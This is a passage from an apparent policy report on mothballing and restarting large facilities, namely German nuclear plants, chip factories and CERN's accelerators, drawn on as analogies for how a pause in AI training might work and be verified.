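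The position had not changed by late 2026. In August the federal government confirmed that all three of the last reactors were being dismantled. In October the owner of the Isar site was considering later uses for it, possibly involving nuclear fusion, according to ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026). On 4 December Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany as the big open question in Europe's return to nuclear power.

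### Demolition as a way of binding later governments

A government that wants a halt to continue after it leaves office can make restarting slower and more expensive for its successors. Demolition does this, and it is harder to undo than a law, which the next parliament can repeal. In an AI pause, governments could likewise have training clusters dismantled instead of left idle.

There is little evidence that Germany's government planned the demolitions to prevent a restart. The owners were following rules and schedules that predated the energy crisis. A law that took effect in June 2017 requires them to dismantle closed plants without delay and at their own cost. Baden-Württemberg issued the dismantling permit for Neckarwestheim 2 shortly before the reactor stopped, and preparing that permit would have taken years. Bavaria's government had campaigned to keep Isar 2 running, yet its environment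 ministry issued the dismantling permit in March 2024. At Philippsburg, the cooling towers came down in 2020 to make room for a converter station on a new power line.

Still, a government can constrain its successors by letting ordinary work continue. In November 2024 the conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, asked for a moratorium on dismantling the last three reactors so that the next government could decide on a restart, Regensburger Nachrichten reported. The work continued. The conservatives won the election in February 2025, and Merz became chancellor that May in coalition with the Social Democrats. His government could have proposed the moratorium itself, but the dismantling has continued. The earlier demolition had made a restart less attractive but had not ruled it out.

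The gap between KernD's lowest and highest estimates implies that a plant's decline could add up to €2bn to the cost of restarting it, making a restart less attractive. KernD expects six reactors to produce about 65 million megawatt-hours a year, or nearly 11 million each. If a reactor earned €30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, it would need about six years to recover the extra €2bn, which is bearable for a plant with decades of operation ahead.

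The restart time may be a bigger obstacle. KernD expects a restart to take three to five years, and a German parliamentary term lasts four. A government that began the work could lose office before the first reactor produced power, and its successor could cancel the project. Peters and Klute therefore call for state guarantees to investors as well as a change in the law. Dismantling increases how long investors would depend on those guarantees.

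## Chip factories idled in downturns and shut by a power cut

A nuclear reactor stops every year or two to refuel, so its operators get regular practice at shutting it down and restarting it. Chip factories run day and night, and their owners try never to stop them. When sales fall, most owners make fewer chips and keep the factory in something close to warm standby. Examples of fully equipped chip factories that restarted after years in cold standby are hard to find, so the evidence comes mainly from short stops, half-used factories in recessions, and buildings that stood empty before their owners bought any machines.

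### Why a chip factory is hard to stop

Chip factories make chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that can each hold hundreds or thousands of them. Machines called tools repeatedly coat each wafer with thin layers, print patterns on them and etch parts of them away. This can take up to 1,000 steps over several months, according to the consultant Pareekh Jain, quoted in *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (Singal, 2026). It requires more than 50 types of equipment and hundreds of chemicals, according to interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*. A large factory holds tens of thousands of unfinished wafers at any time, and a wafer that stops partway through a step is often ruined.

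A chip factory has to keep its air clean and its temperature steady even when it is making nothing. NXP, a Dutch chip maker with two factories in Austin, Texas, keeps its clean rooms within one degree of their target temperature and checks its tools for particles a thousandth as wide as a human hair. If the air conditioning fails, moisture can condense on surfaces and start oxidation, which creates particles. The factory also stores large tanks of gases and volatile chemicals, and the systems that keep them safe need electricity.

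Ed Latson, who heads an Austin manufacturers' association, calls the minimum supply of electricity "idle power" in KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. It lets a factory run its safety systems and protect its tools and the wafers inside them.

Even a brief power cut causes a lot of work at a chip factory. In September 2021 the German chip maker Infineon lost power at its Dresden factory for twenty minutes. Emergency generators could supply only the most important systems, and much of the equipment went into an emergency stop. SemiMedia reported that Infineon's chief operating officer, Jochen Hanebeck, expected to need a week or two to find out what had happened to the unfinished chips.

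### The forced shutdown in Austin in 2021

In February 2021 a severe winter storm left Texas short of electricity. On the 15th the state's grid operator told Austin's power company to cut demand by more than 700 megawatts, and the cuts lasted three days, according to the Austin Monitor. The power company ordered every chip maker in the city to idle or shut down. NXP, Samsung and Infineon complied, and an industry coalition said they had done so safely, Evertiq reported.

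NXP normally takes about a week to idle one factory for maintenance and another two weeks to restart it. The slow descent protects the tools and the unfinished wafers. This time the company had a few hours, and its own account of the shutdown and restart goes roughly like this:

1. When the electricity went off, backup generators kept the chemical tanks and safety systems running. The natural gas supply then fell almost to zero, and NXP switched to diesel.
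2. Everyone left except about 20 people at each factory, who watched over the site around the clock. Many of them slept there on cots.
3. Once the utilities returned in late February, crews restored the safety systems, heating and cooling, and spent several days testing the air for gases.
4. More staff went back into the clean rooms on 27 February. They inspected the wafers and began powering up just under 1,000 tools in each factory, which took many days.
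5. They measured the particles in each tool and spent several more days proving that the tools were fit for production.

The two factories had resumed initial production by 11 March, but NXP was still checking the safety of the buildings in mid-March.

Crews also had to repair damage that the designers had not expected. Copper pipes had burst inside the air handlers, which heat and cool the clean room air, and a cast-iron valve had cracked. NXP had expected the air handlers to last as long as the factory, so the building had no built-in way to remove them. Workers cut the damaged units free, opened the roof and used a crane to lift out the 1,000-pound pieces with less than 12 inches to spare.

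This damage came mostly from days of record cold without heating, so a factory that stops in mild weather, or keeps the power it needs while idle, should avoid most of it.

| Company | Utilities restored | Return of production | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP (two factories) | By 27 February | First production by 11 March | About a month of wafers, and $100m of revenue |
| Samsung | 20 February (power) | 90 per cent of normal by 31 March | 71,000 wafers, or 300bn to 400bn won |
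| Infineon | Within a week | Resumed by 19 March, with normal output expected in June | Revenue in the high tens of millions of euros |

The figures for NXP and Infineon come from company statements (NXP, 2021; Infineon, 2021). *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (Kim, 2021) reports the losses Samsung gave in an earnings call. The losses were between $270m and $360m, according to Data Center Dynamics, or about $3,800 to $5,100 per wafer.

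Samsung lost power for at most five days but needed almost six weeks to get back to 90 per cent of its output. NXP took about twelve days from re-entering the clean rooms to its first production, which is close to its normal restart time. The sudden stop therefore seems to have hurt NXP more through damage, spoiled wafers and slow recovery than through the restart procedure.

The long production process also delays recovery. A factory that has lost its unfinished wafers has to send new ones through every step before it can sell anything, so even a perfect restart may produce no chips for months. Infineon could not make up the lost output later, because its factory was already running at full capacity before the storm.

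Newer factories probably take longer to recover. Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics estimated for Singal that a factory making 28-nanometre chips, a technology more than a decade old, would need two weeks to return to full production after a seven-day strike. Faruqui estimated four to six weeks for a factory making advanced 3-nanometre chips, at several times the cost. These are one consultant's estimates, and recovery time also depends on the type of interruption. Chip makers had about 70 per cent of the affected tools working again within ten hours of an earthquake in Taiwan in 2024, but the Japanese company Renesas needed more than three months to recover from a factory fire in 2021.

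### Samsung's preparations for a strike in 2026

In May 2026 Samsung had a week's notice of a possible stop in production, because its South Korean chip workers planned to strike for 18 days from 21 May over bonuses. A one-day walkout in April had already cut output during the affected shift by 58 per cent at its foundry lines, which make chips for other companies, and by 18 per cent at its memory lines, according to Fortune (2026). Chip factories are highly automated, but people still have to do quality checks at various points before the line can move on.

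Samsung began a "warm-down", the industry's term for slowing production gradually, on 14 May. An abrupt stop upsets the temperature and pressure inside the tools and can ruin the wafers. The company fed about 30 per cent fewer new wafers than normal into some lines, The Financial News (2026) reported, and moved unfinished ones on to stages where they could wait safely. It also removed about 15,000 wafer storage pods from the transport system at its Pyeongtaek site, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026).

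A court had ruled that safety work, and work that keeps products from deteriorating, must continue at normal staffing during a strike. Samsung calculated that this would take 7,087 people a day, equal to about a seventh of the 48,000 workers who planned to strike, according to The Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026). The figure is a rough guide to the staff a stopped chip business needs in warm standby, though Samsung had a reason to ask for as many people as the court would allow. A longer halt would need fewer once the wafers were finished or in storage. NXP managed with about 20 people at each factory, but only for two weeks and with nearly everything switched off.

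Estimates of the cost of a complete shutdown ranged from 30 trillion to 100 trillion won ($20bn to $67bn). The lower figure matches the union's warning, and the union had an interest in making a strike look expensive. The workers called off the strike after Samsung agreed to put 10.5 per cent of its chip division's operating profit into bonuses, so the estimates were never tested.

If an AI pause extended to chip production, a few weeks' notice would spare the factories much of the damage seen in Austin and give them time to finish and ship many of the chips already in production.

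### Half-used factories in downturns

In a recession, chip makers usually keep their factories open but start fewer wafers. Worldwide utilisation, the share of capacity in use, fell to 58 per cent in the first quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis, from almost 70 per cent a quarter earlier, according to Circuits Assembly's *Q1 semi capacity utilization plunges*. The research firm iSuppli, using a different measure, put it at 49 per cent, Evertiq reported.

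Companies laid off factory staff and switched off surplus tools, but total capacity shrank by only about 3 per cent, from 756 million to 732 million square inches of silicon a quarter, Silicon Semiconductor reported. Around half the capacity was unused at the time, so most of the unused capacity stayed available. iSuppli soon forecast that utilisation would recover to 75 per cent by the third quarter.

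China's chip factories ran at 43 per cent of capacity in early 2009, far below the average and down from 92 per cent five years before. The price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had dropped to a third of what it cost to make, according to InternetNews' *Idle Hands in China's Chip Business*. Running a factory at that price could still make sense, but only if stopping would have saved less than a third of the cost. Dixit and Pindyck's model of laid-up ships also predicts that owners will wait before they stop operating at a loss.

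A chip factory has high fixed costs, which the owner normally spreads over all the chips it makes. When production is unusually low, accounting rules require the owner to count the fixed costs not assigned to chips as an expense straight away. This is known as an idle-capacity or underutilisation charge.

Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2009), its report to investors for the first quarter, includes such costs in its cost of sales. Revenue fell by 26 per cent from a year earlier, to $7,145m, but the cost of sales fell by only 13 per cent, to $3,907m. If the cost of sales had fallen as fast as revenue, it would have been about $600m lower. Changes in prices and inventories also affect this figure, so it is only a rough estimate of such costs.

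The next deep downturn, in 2023, followed the same pattern. SEMI (2024), the chip equipment industry's trade association, reported that utilisation was still falling in early 2024, but that some factories had reached their low point at the end of 2023, when AI demand began to lift orders. Shipments of blank wafers were 13 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier.

Companies also put off building new factories. Intel announced in September 2024 that it would pause its projects in Germany and Poland for about two years, and the American company SkyWater dropped a $1.8bn factory in Indiana. Evertiq's *Fab delays and cancellations start to pile up* lists these and several others, including Wolfspeed's decision to close an older factory in North Carolina because a newer one could produce more cheaply. Delaying a factory costs much less than idling one, because the owner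 has not yet bought the tools.

By May 2026 the memory market had turned around. Global DRAM stocks covered only four to six weeks of demand, so manufacturers had a strong incentive to run their lines at full capacity.

### The power an idle factory still uses

A large chip factory uses about 100 megawatts, according to SEMI's *Being "Idle" to Make Money* (2018). Much of this goes to air conditioning, chillers and clean rooms, which need nearly the same power whatever the output. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) treats these fixed loads as the larger part of a factory's consumption. The tools use much of the rest, and they may not use less when they have no wafers to process.

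Some chipmaking tools used almost as much energy idle as working, according to measurements from 2000 reported in Semiconductor Digest's *Strategies for energy reduction in semiconductor manufacturing* (2008). Vacuum pumps and heating used 70 to 90 per cent of a tool's power and kept running between batches.

SEMI has since published three standards that deal with this waste. S23 is a guide to measuring and reducing the energy that tools use, and it defines several modes:

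- **Process:** the tool is working on wafers.
- **Idle:** the tool uses less energy but can return to work within 15 seconds.
- **Rest:** the tool has automatically dropped to a lower level of power than idle.
- **Sleep:** the tool has powered down further on an outside command, and needs some time to get back to idle.

*SEMI's S23 Standard* (Jones, 2022) explains that S23 compares tools by assuming they spend 70 per cent of the year processing, 25 per cent in the three low-power modes and 5 per cent out of service.

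The other two standards cover the messages used to control these modes. Under E167, the factory's control system can send a tool a message to save energy when no wafers are due. Under E175, the tool passes the message on to its vacuum pumps and the equipment that cleans its waste gases, which slow down and then return to full power before the next wafer arrives.

Adoption has been slow. Ma's 2025 paper, *Discussion on Energy-Saving Design of Semiconductor Equipment Based on SEMI S23*, drew on 150 field measurement reports and found that many tools still had no sleep or low-power mode, only a standby mode that used a lot of energy. Factory managers worry that a pump might not restore the vacuum properly and that this would harm the next wafers. Their caution is understandable given the sums involved. A 2006 study estimated that running 600 pumps more efficiently would save a factory about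 $600,000 a year, equal to the loss on only 120 to 160 wafers at Samsung's Austin rate. A later model by the software company AIS Automation put the possible savings from all the standards at €4.3m a year, which makes a stronger case for adopting them.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much power a whole factory draws when idle. It can be estimated roughly by assuming that the tools and their pumps account for 45 per cent of the normal load and the building for 55 per cent. An older benchmark from EPRI put chillers at about 25 per cent of a factory's electricity, and half of that might go to removing heat from the tools. The costs below are for a 100-megawatt factory at $60 per megawatt-hour, the price assumed for Three Mile Island.

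| State of the idle factory | Share of normal power | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in high-energy standby | Up to 100 per cent | $53m |
| Tools in a sleep mode that halves their power | 78 per cent | $41m |
| Tools off, clean rooms still running | 43 per cent | $23m |

A factory in warm standby could use nearly as much electricity as a working one. If governments ever agreed to halt chip production, inspectors therefore could not rely on power use to check that a factory had stopped. They would learn more from tracking deliveries of blank wafers, because a factory cannot make chips without them.

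### Three idle factories that later made chips

Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, closed its memory chip factory in Gresham, Oregon, in November 2001. It had spent $350m converting the production lines a year earlier, according to GlobeSt's *Microchip Technology agrees to buy Fujitsu plant for $183.5M* (2002). In August 2002 the American company Microchip Technology bought the site, including the installed tools, for about half that sum. It later described the price as "10 cents on the dollar".

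Microchip budgeted $20m for work on the building, while a new factory would have cost at least $1bn. By March 2003, seven months after the purchase, 91 per cent of the chips in the first full batch of wafers were usable, according to siliconindia's *Microchip announces high yield from Gresham facility* (2003). IndustryWeek's *Empty Plant Attracts Microchip Technology* (2004) reported that one of the plant's attractions was that many of Fujitsu's former workers still lived nearby. The building and tools had been idle, and the workers away from the plant, for less than a year.

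Bob Lloyd, Microchip's vice president in charge of facilities, suggested that Fujitsu had been about to turn off the air-handling equipment when the sale went through (Lyne and Bruns, 2002, *Oregon Incentives, Idle Plant Are 'Fab' for Microchip's Expansion Plans*). Lloyd said that after a shutoff, nobody could have trusted the cleanliness of the air and water systems, and the factory would have been "virtually non-viable" for the chips Microchip wanted to make. He was speaking for the buyer and could not confirm Fujitsu's plans, but NXP's experience supports his concern about air handling.

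Microchip already owned another idle factory, in Puyallup, Washington, and had expected to start that one first. It chose Gresham instead because of the condition of the plant, the tools and the available workers. It also received $17.3m in tax incentives from Oregon, and according to Lloyd it would not have considered the purchase without them.

The other two factories had no tools in them while they stood idle. Texas Instruments finished the building for its factory in Richardson, Texas, in 2006. Its policy was to put up buildings before it needed them and install equipment in stages as demand grew, according to Electronicstalk. The building stood almost unused until September 2009, when the company announced it would start moving in tools the next month. It had bought many of them for $172m from the Virginia factory of Qimonda, a bankrupt memory-chip maker, Semiconductor Digest reported.

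Texas Instruments hoped to produce chips by the end of 2010. Its *TI's manufacturing presence in Richardson, Texas* (2026) says production began in 2011, so the factory took more than a year to start up even though its building was already complete.

Intel's Fab 42, in Chandler, Arizona, sat unused for longer. Intel completed the building, including its heating and air conditioning, in late 2013, but decided in early 2014 not to equip it because demand was uncertain. bit-tech's *Intel shelves delayed Fab 42 facility* quoted a spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, as saying that "the actual tools, the expensive stuff, are not in there". Channel Futures' *Intel Tables New Arizona Fab, PC Slump Casualty?* reported that the tools would have taken about two-thirds of the investment. If the total was the usually cited $5bn, Intel had spent about $1.7bn on the building and avoided spending about $3.3bn on tools.

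In February 2017 Intel announced it would invest another $7bn to complete the factory. The City of Chandler's *Semiconductor Industry Investment Timeline in Chandler* records that the factory became fully operational in 2020. By then it was making 10-nanometre chips, a newer generation than the 14-nanometre ones Intel had planned.

| Factory | Left idle | Idle before the decision to use it | From decision to production | Known cost |
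|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gresham | Building and tools | 9 months | 7 months | $204m, including the purchase |
| Richardson | Building | About 3 years | More than a year | $172m for the first tools |
| Fab 42 | Building | About 3 years | About 3 years | $7bn |

The idle buildings saved Texas Instruments and Intel little time, because most of the work lay in buying, installing and adjusting the tools. Leaving the buildings empty did save money, because unused tools lose value. If $7bn of equipment stays useful for seven years, it loses $1bn of value in each idle year, many times the cost of an idle factory's electricity. Keeping all 3,000 workers planned for Fab 42 would add $600m a year, at $200,000 each. The break-even rule for choosing between warm and cold standby leaves out the tools' loss of value, since they go out of date equally fast in both. But that loss makes either kind of standby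 less attractive than it would otherwise be, compared with selling the tools.

### Closures and the market for used tools

Between 2009 and 2017, chip makers closed 92 factories or converted them to other products, according to IC Insights' *92 IC Wafer Fabs Closed or Repurposed From 2009-2017* (2018). Forty-seven of these changes came in 2009 and 2010, during and just after the recession. Of the 92 factories, 34 were in Japan, 30 in North America, 17 in Europe and 11 in the rest of Asia.

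Most of the 92 factories were outdated. About two-thirds used wafers 150 or 200 millimetres across, while the newest factories used 300-millimetre wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer has four times the area of a 150-millimetre one and 2.25 times that of a 200-millimetre one, so each pass through the factory yields far more chips. An owner who mothballed an old factory would have paid to preserve an already uncompetitive plant that would be further behind when the market recovered. Mergers also left companies with more factories than they needed, and other companies stopped making their own chips and bought them from specialised manufacturers.

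Even a working factory can lose most of its value this way. The chip maker LSI built a factory in Gresham for $1bn and sold it for $105m in 2006, according to GlobeSt's *User closes on $105M chip manufacturing plant* (2006). A year earlier, a company source had said the factory could still be profitable for a manufacturer with several customers.

Newer factories closed less often, and some stayed in use under a different owner or with a different product. Renesas sold a 300-millimetre factory to Sony in 2014, and Sony converted it to make image sensors. Samsung did the same with one of its own memory factories in 2017.

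If nobody wants the whole factory, other chip makers may still want its tools. After the Virginia purchase, Texas Instruments bought more than 100 additional tools from Qimonda's factories there and in Dresden, according to Electronic Specifier's *TI further increases Analog production capacity*. The tools sell for less if the owner waits, which is a reason to sell them soon after closing. Once they are gone, restarting the factory means equipping it from scratch, as at Fab 42.

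A chip factory's tools can be moved and used again, so stripping the factory does not remove its capacity from the world as cutting up a reactor does. Qimonda's tools were put back into use in Texas, about 2,000 kilometres from the closed factory. If a halt depended on closing chip factories, the other parties would need to know where the tools had gone as well as whether the buildings were empty.

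## Stopping and restarting particle accelerators

Particle accelerators speed up charged particles, often so that physicists can collide them and study the debris. Unlike chip makers, who try never to stop their factories, the operators of large accelerators plan stops years ahead. The largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel near Geneva. CERN, the European laboratory that owns it, normally stops it every winter and shuts it down for two years or more every few years. The third of these long shutdowns began in June 2026. CERN's *Long Shutdown 3* describes planned shutdowns as an integral part of an accelerator's life, especially for machines that run close to absolute zero.

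### Warming, servicing and cooling the magnets

Magnets keep the LHC's protons on their circular path. The 1,232 main magnets, called dipoles, need 11,850 amps to reach their full design strength. Ordinary wire would overheat at that current, so the magnets use superconducting coils, which lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Liquid helium keeps the coils at 1.9 kelvin (−271.3 °C). The ring has eight sectors, which CERN can warm and cool separately.

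The second long shutdown began in December 2018, and the LHC returned to operation in 2022. Each sector went through these steps:

1. **Warming.** Crews drew off the helium and let the magnets return to room temperature, which took about four weeks per sector. The whole system holds at least 135 tonnes of helium. CERN stored some of it and left about 80 tonnes with its suppliers, according to CERN's *LS2 Report*.
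2. **Servicing.** CERN sent most of its 70 helium compressors to Germany and Sweden for a full overhaul, their motors to Italy and a set of special cold compressors to Japan. The cooling system alone needed more than 4,000 maintenance jobs. In the tunnel, crews replaced 19 dipoles and improved the insulation of the diodes that protect the others.
3. **Cooling.** Refrigerators brought the magnets down to 80 kelvin, then to 4.5 and finally to 1.9. This took around seven weeks per sector. Cooling the whole ring uses some 10,000 tonnes of liquid nitrogen, according to CERN's *Cryogenics*, because the magnets weigh about 36,000 tonnes.
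4. **Testing.** The plan allowed two weeks for electrical checks, one for the protection systems and five for running current through the circuits.
5. **Retraining.** Engineers had another eight weeks per sector to bring the dipoles back to full current.

Excluding servicing, these steps take 27 weeks per sector. Work on the sectors overlaps, but a complete warm-up still puts the LHC out of use for about half a year, even if nothing needs repair. CERN therefore postpones jobs until the long shutdowns and keeps the magnets cold during shorter stops. To replace one faulty dipole in the winter of 2016–17, it warmed only that sector and held the other seven at 20 kelvin, according to CERN Courier's *LHC cold and preparing for beam* (2017). The machine stopped in December and was due to receive protons again in May.

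### Retraining the dipoles

After a long halt, engineers may have to retrain the LHC's superconducting magnets by repeatedly raising the current in them. As the current in a dipole magnet rises, the magnetic force on the coil grows. Part of the winding may slip slightly, and the friction heats the wire enough to end its superconductivity at that spot, which is called a quench. A protection system detects the quench, spreads the heat over the whole magnet so that the coil does not burn, and takes the current out of the circuit. Helium then cools the magnet again, and the engineers repeat the test. The winding has usually settled into a firmer position, so the magnet reaches a higher current before it quenches again, if it quenches at all.

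CERN had tested and trained every dipole before installing it, and expected most of them to stay trained. But in early 2008, some began to quench at currents equivalent to a beam energy of about 5.5 TeV (tera-electronvolts), well below the design energy of 7 TeV. CERN lowered its first target to 5 TeV to avoid a long training campaign, according to *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016). Brüning and Zerlauth (2025) write in *LHC operation and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade project* that the dipoles' considerable loss of training after each warm-up was also a surprise.

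In 2015, after the first long shutdown, the LHC's dipoles needed 172 quenches to reach 6.5 TeV, according to CERN's Ezio Todesco. After the second, they needed at least 504, the sum of the sector figures in *Summary of the Post-Long Shutdown 2 LHC Hardware Commissioning Campaign*, by Apollonio, Bednarek and colleagues. That sum leaves out earlier quenches in two sectors that CERN had to warm up again. The target was only slightly higher after the second shutdown, at 6.8 TeV for five sectors and 7 TeV for the other three.

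Most recoveries from a quench took six to eight hours, so a sector could have about two training quenches a day. The slowest sector needed 87 quenches, or roughly six weeks of quenching and cooling, which was within the eight weeks planned. Faults caused much longer delays.

| Fault found during the restart | Time to warm, repair and cool the sector |
|---|---|
| Short circuit at a dipole's electrical connection | 10.5 weeks |
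| Short circuit at a similar connection on a focusing magnet | 11 weeks |
| Short circuit inside a dipole coil, after a training quench | 20 weeks |
| Damaged protective diode, after a quench during training | 18 weeks |

The first fault was a type that appears when metal contracts during cooling, and the last two appeared during training. The restart procedure therefore exposed weaknesses that had not stopped the machine before, and probably caused some of the damage. After the third and fourth faults, CERN's management settled for 6.8 TeV instead of 7, because every further quench risked another failure. A test with protons in October 2021 revealed a faulty metal contact in one sector, which had to go through the whole cycle again. That sector was ready on 14 April 2022, eighteen months after the first sector had begun to cool. By then, engineers had run 41,165 tests, about twice as many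 as a full campaign requires.

The shutdown also left damage that retraining could not fix. Circulating protons produce a cloud of electrons inside the beam pipe, and the electrons heat its lining. After crews opened the ring to the air, the lining in some sectors gave off electrons more readily than before, while other sectors stayed the same or improved. Brüning and Zerlauth conclude that CERN will have to treat the lining's surface during the current shutdown, because the cooling system could not otherwise handle the stronger beams CERN plans to run.

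All this happened at a fully staffed facility with a generous maintenance programme. Because the stop was planned, the work was orderly, but the restart was still slow.

### The accident of September 2008

The LHC's longest unplanned stop began on 19 September 2008, nine days after protons first went round the ring. Engineers were raising the current in the last sector when a badly soldered joint between two magnets failed. The resulting electric arc tore open the helium lines and the vacuum system, and the failure affected most of the sector's magnets.

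Repairs and testing lasted until November 2009, 14 months after the accident, though the delay had seemed short at first. Discover's *Large Hadron Collider Mishap Could Delay Particle Smashing for Weeks* reported an estimate that recooling the magnets would normally take about two weeks. Press reports at the time put the repair bill at a few tens of millions of Swiss francs, around 1 per cent of the machine's construction cost.

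The accident also limited the machine's energy for years. Engineers could not rule out similar faults in other joints, so they restarted at 3.5 TeV, half the design energy, where a repeat was impossible. They raised the energy to 4 TeV in 2012. Measurements during those years revealed more weak joints and gave CERN what it needed to plan a full repair. CERN spent the first long shutdown, from 2013 to early 2015, repairing and reinforcing all of these joints, and the LHC then ran at 6.5 TeV. One bad joint therefore limited the LHC for more than six years, but the machine ran for three of those years and produced results, including the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

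### Shorter running in the energy crisis

CERN draws about 200 megawatts of electricity at its peak, usually between May and mid-December, and about 80 in winter. During an electricity shortage in 2022, its French supplier, EDF, asked it to begin its winter stop two weeks early, according to the CERN Council. CERN stopped on 28 November and cut its planned running time for 2023 by 20 per cent.

Physics World's *CERN slashes experiment time next year by 20% as energy costs bite* (2022) reported that cost was one reason for the cuts, although CERN bought 70 to 75 per cent of its electricity at a regulated French price. Serge Claudet, who chaired CERN's energy management panel, said the main concern was keeping the region's grid stable. Swissinfo's *CERN drafts plans to idle accelerators due to Europe's energy crunch* reported that CERN planned to idle its other accelerators first to avoid shutting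 down the LHC suddenly.

CERN also agreed to reduce its demand for three to six hours at a time if EDF gave two days' notice, and to try to accept up to three such requests a week. By contrast, Austin's chip makers had only hours to shut down in February 2021. An agreement like CERN's lets a facility's operator choose what to switch off and in what order, though it cannot prevent a blackout.

The longer winter stop in 2023 lasted 19 weeks and saved about 70 gigawatt-hours, according to CERN's *Energy*. That was only about 6 per cent of the electricity CERN would otherwise have used that year, although running time fell by a fifth.

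A long shutdown saves more because CERN can turn off the LHC's cooling system, which needs 40 megawatts to keep the magnets at 1.9 kelvin. CERN expects new solar contracts for 140 gigawatt-hours a year to cover 30 per cent of its consumption during shutdowns, which implies that it uses roughly 470 gigawatt-hours in a shutdown year. It used 1,290 gigawatt-hours in 2024, a year of normal operation. At the $60 per megawatt-hour assumed for the chip factory, the electricity would cost about $28m in a shutdown year and $77m in an operating year.

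These savings are small for an organisation of CERN's size. Energy accounts for 5 to 10 per cent of its budget when the accelerators are running, so cutting electricity use by almost two-thirds saves perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of the budget. CERN still needs the rest for staff, equipment and repairs. At the same assumed price, keeping the LHC cold for a year would cost at most $21m in electricity. For a stop of a few months with little work to do in the tunnel, that is a reasonable price for avoiding a full warm-up and the magnet retraining that follows.

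### The shutdown of 2026 to 2030

Operators removed the last beams from the LHC on 27 June 2026, and CERN announced the start of the third long shutdown two days later. The smaller accelerators that feed the LHC ran until 31 August. *All CERN accelerators now on the road to HiLumi* (Schaeffer, 2026) reports that these are due to restart in stages from 2028, and the LHC in mid-2030.

CERN could not have postponed this stop for long. Radiation from the collisions is wearing out the magnets that focus the beams on either side of the two largest experiments. In simulations, the dose at some points in the magnets exceeds the level at which most of their insulation turns brittle. The magnets were designed to last for 300 units of collision data, and CERN had extended that to about 500 by spreading the radiation more evenly.

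The shutdown is part of a larger upgrade, the High-Luminosity LHC, which should collect ten times as much data as the original design by the early 2040s. Crews are dismantling 1.2 kilometres of the ring. They began removing 28 superconducting magnets in September 2026, and the first of the new focusing magnets should reach the tunnel in early 2029 (Schaeffer, 2026, *The disconnection of the LHC has begun*). CERN's council approved the upgrade in 2016 with a materials budget of about 950m Swiss francs over more than a decade, excluding staff and the renovation of the other accelerators.

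The early stages of the shutdown look much like decommissioning, since workers cut connections and remove radioactive equipment in both cases. Unlike decommissioning, the shutdown has replacement magnets, about half of which were complete by 2025, and staff and money committed to installing them.

### LEP and the Tevatron

CERN also closed the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) for good in 2000 and reused its tunnel for the LHC. Engineers had planned this since they began studying the LHC in 1983, before LEP was built. In LEP's last months, its physicists saw possible signs of the Higgs boson and asked for another year. CERN refused because that would have delayed the LHC. The Higgs later turned out to be too heavy for LEP to have produced at the energies it reached, so the refusal did less harm than its opponents feared.

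CERN dismantled LEP but kept the tunnel and much of the supporting equipment. Helium refrigerators from 1994 still cool the LHC, after upgrades that raised their capacity from 12 to 16 kilowatts, and in one case to 18. LEP could not have restarted once the LHC occupied its tunnel, but CERN kept most of what would have been hardest to replace, including its experienced staff.

The Tevatron, at Fermilab near Chicago, was the world's most powerful collider until the LHC overtook it. Its physicists wanted to run it until 2014, which would have required roughly $35m a year in extra funding. The US Department of Energy did not provide the money, and the machine closed on 30 September 2011. Fermilab kept several of the smaller accelerators that had fed it and adapted them to make beams of neutrinos and muons.

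No breakdown forced the Tevatron to close, but it soon had little left to offer as a collider. Before the LHC, experiments worldwide had recorded about 11 units of data from collisions of this type, most of it at the Tevatron. In 2024 alone, each of the LHC's two largest experiments collected more than 120 units, at about seven times the Tevatron's energy. Preserving the Tevatron would have meant paying to keep an obsolete machine, as with many of the chip factories that closed after 2009.

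### Scheduled and open-ended halts

CERN can keep its staff and funding through long shutdowns partly because its member states pay yearly contributions whether or not the accelerator is running. Exelon, by contrast, lost all its revenue from Three Mile Island Unit 1 on the day the reactor closed, and would have lost money every month it kept a full crew.

Staff who would be idle in an ordinary lay-up also have work to do, because they are building the next version of the machine. On 31 August 2026 the head of CERN's operations group handed responsibility to the head of the shutdown team. Thousands of specialists will take part in the shutdown, and physicists still have years of collision data to analyse.

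A return date helps CERN coordinate with outside organisations. Suppliers can hold its helium, and workshops in several countries can reserve time for its compressors. The date also lets CERN start the slow parts of the restart early. The smaller accelerators will run for up to two years before the LHC needs them, which gives their operators time to practise and find faults.

The restart date doesn't have to be exact. At the end of 2018, CERN expected to restart the LHC in 2021. The pandemic and faults found during cooling and magnet training delayed the restart until 2022, but it was never in doubt because the member states kept paying and the physicists still wanted the data.

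But a restart date is not enough without money and a reason to restart. Ontario's Pickering A reactors also had return dates, and their owner still abandoned two of the four after seeing what the first restart had cost. CERN is also an unusually favourable case because it is a public laboratory with one main machine and no competitor of the same size. No large accelerator on record has stopped indefinitely with its staff retained, so nobody can separate the effect of a restart date from the effect of funding.

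A pause in AI training that lasted until somebody showed training to be safe would be open-ended. Governments could instead agree on a fixed term and decide at the end whether to renew it, but staff and investors would consider the chance of renewal as well as the official end date. A one-year pause with an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time would last five years on average. Engineers with other offers might leave in the first year unless their employers had both the money to keep them and useful work for them to do.

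## Halts that other states had to judge at Yongbyon and the Nevada test site

When a state stops making or testing nuclear weapons, its rivals worry that it will secretly resume, so they want to know how quickly it could do so and how much warning they would get. CERN's member states never had to worry about this with the LHC. North Korea has twice agreed to stop making plutonium at its Yongbyon complex, and it resumed both times. The United States has conducted no explosive nuclear test since 1992, but it has remained able to conduct one at its test site in Nevada.

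### The freeze of 1994

At Yongbyon, one plant made uranium fuel, a small reactor turned some of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant extracted the plutonium from the used fuel. The reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

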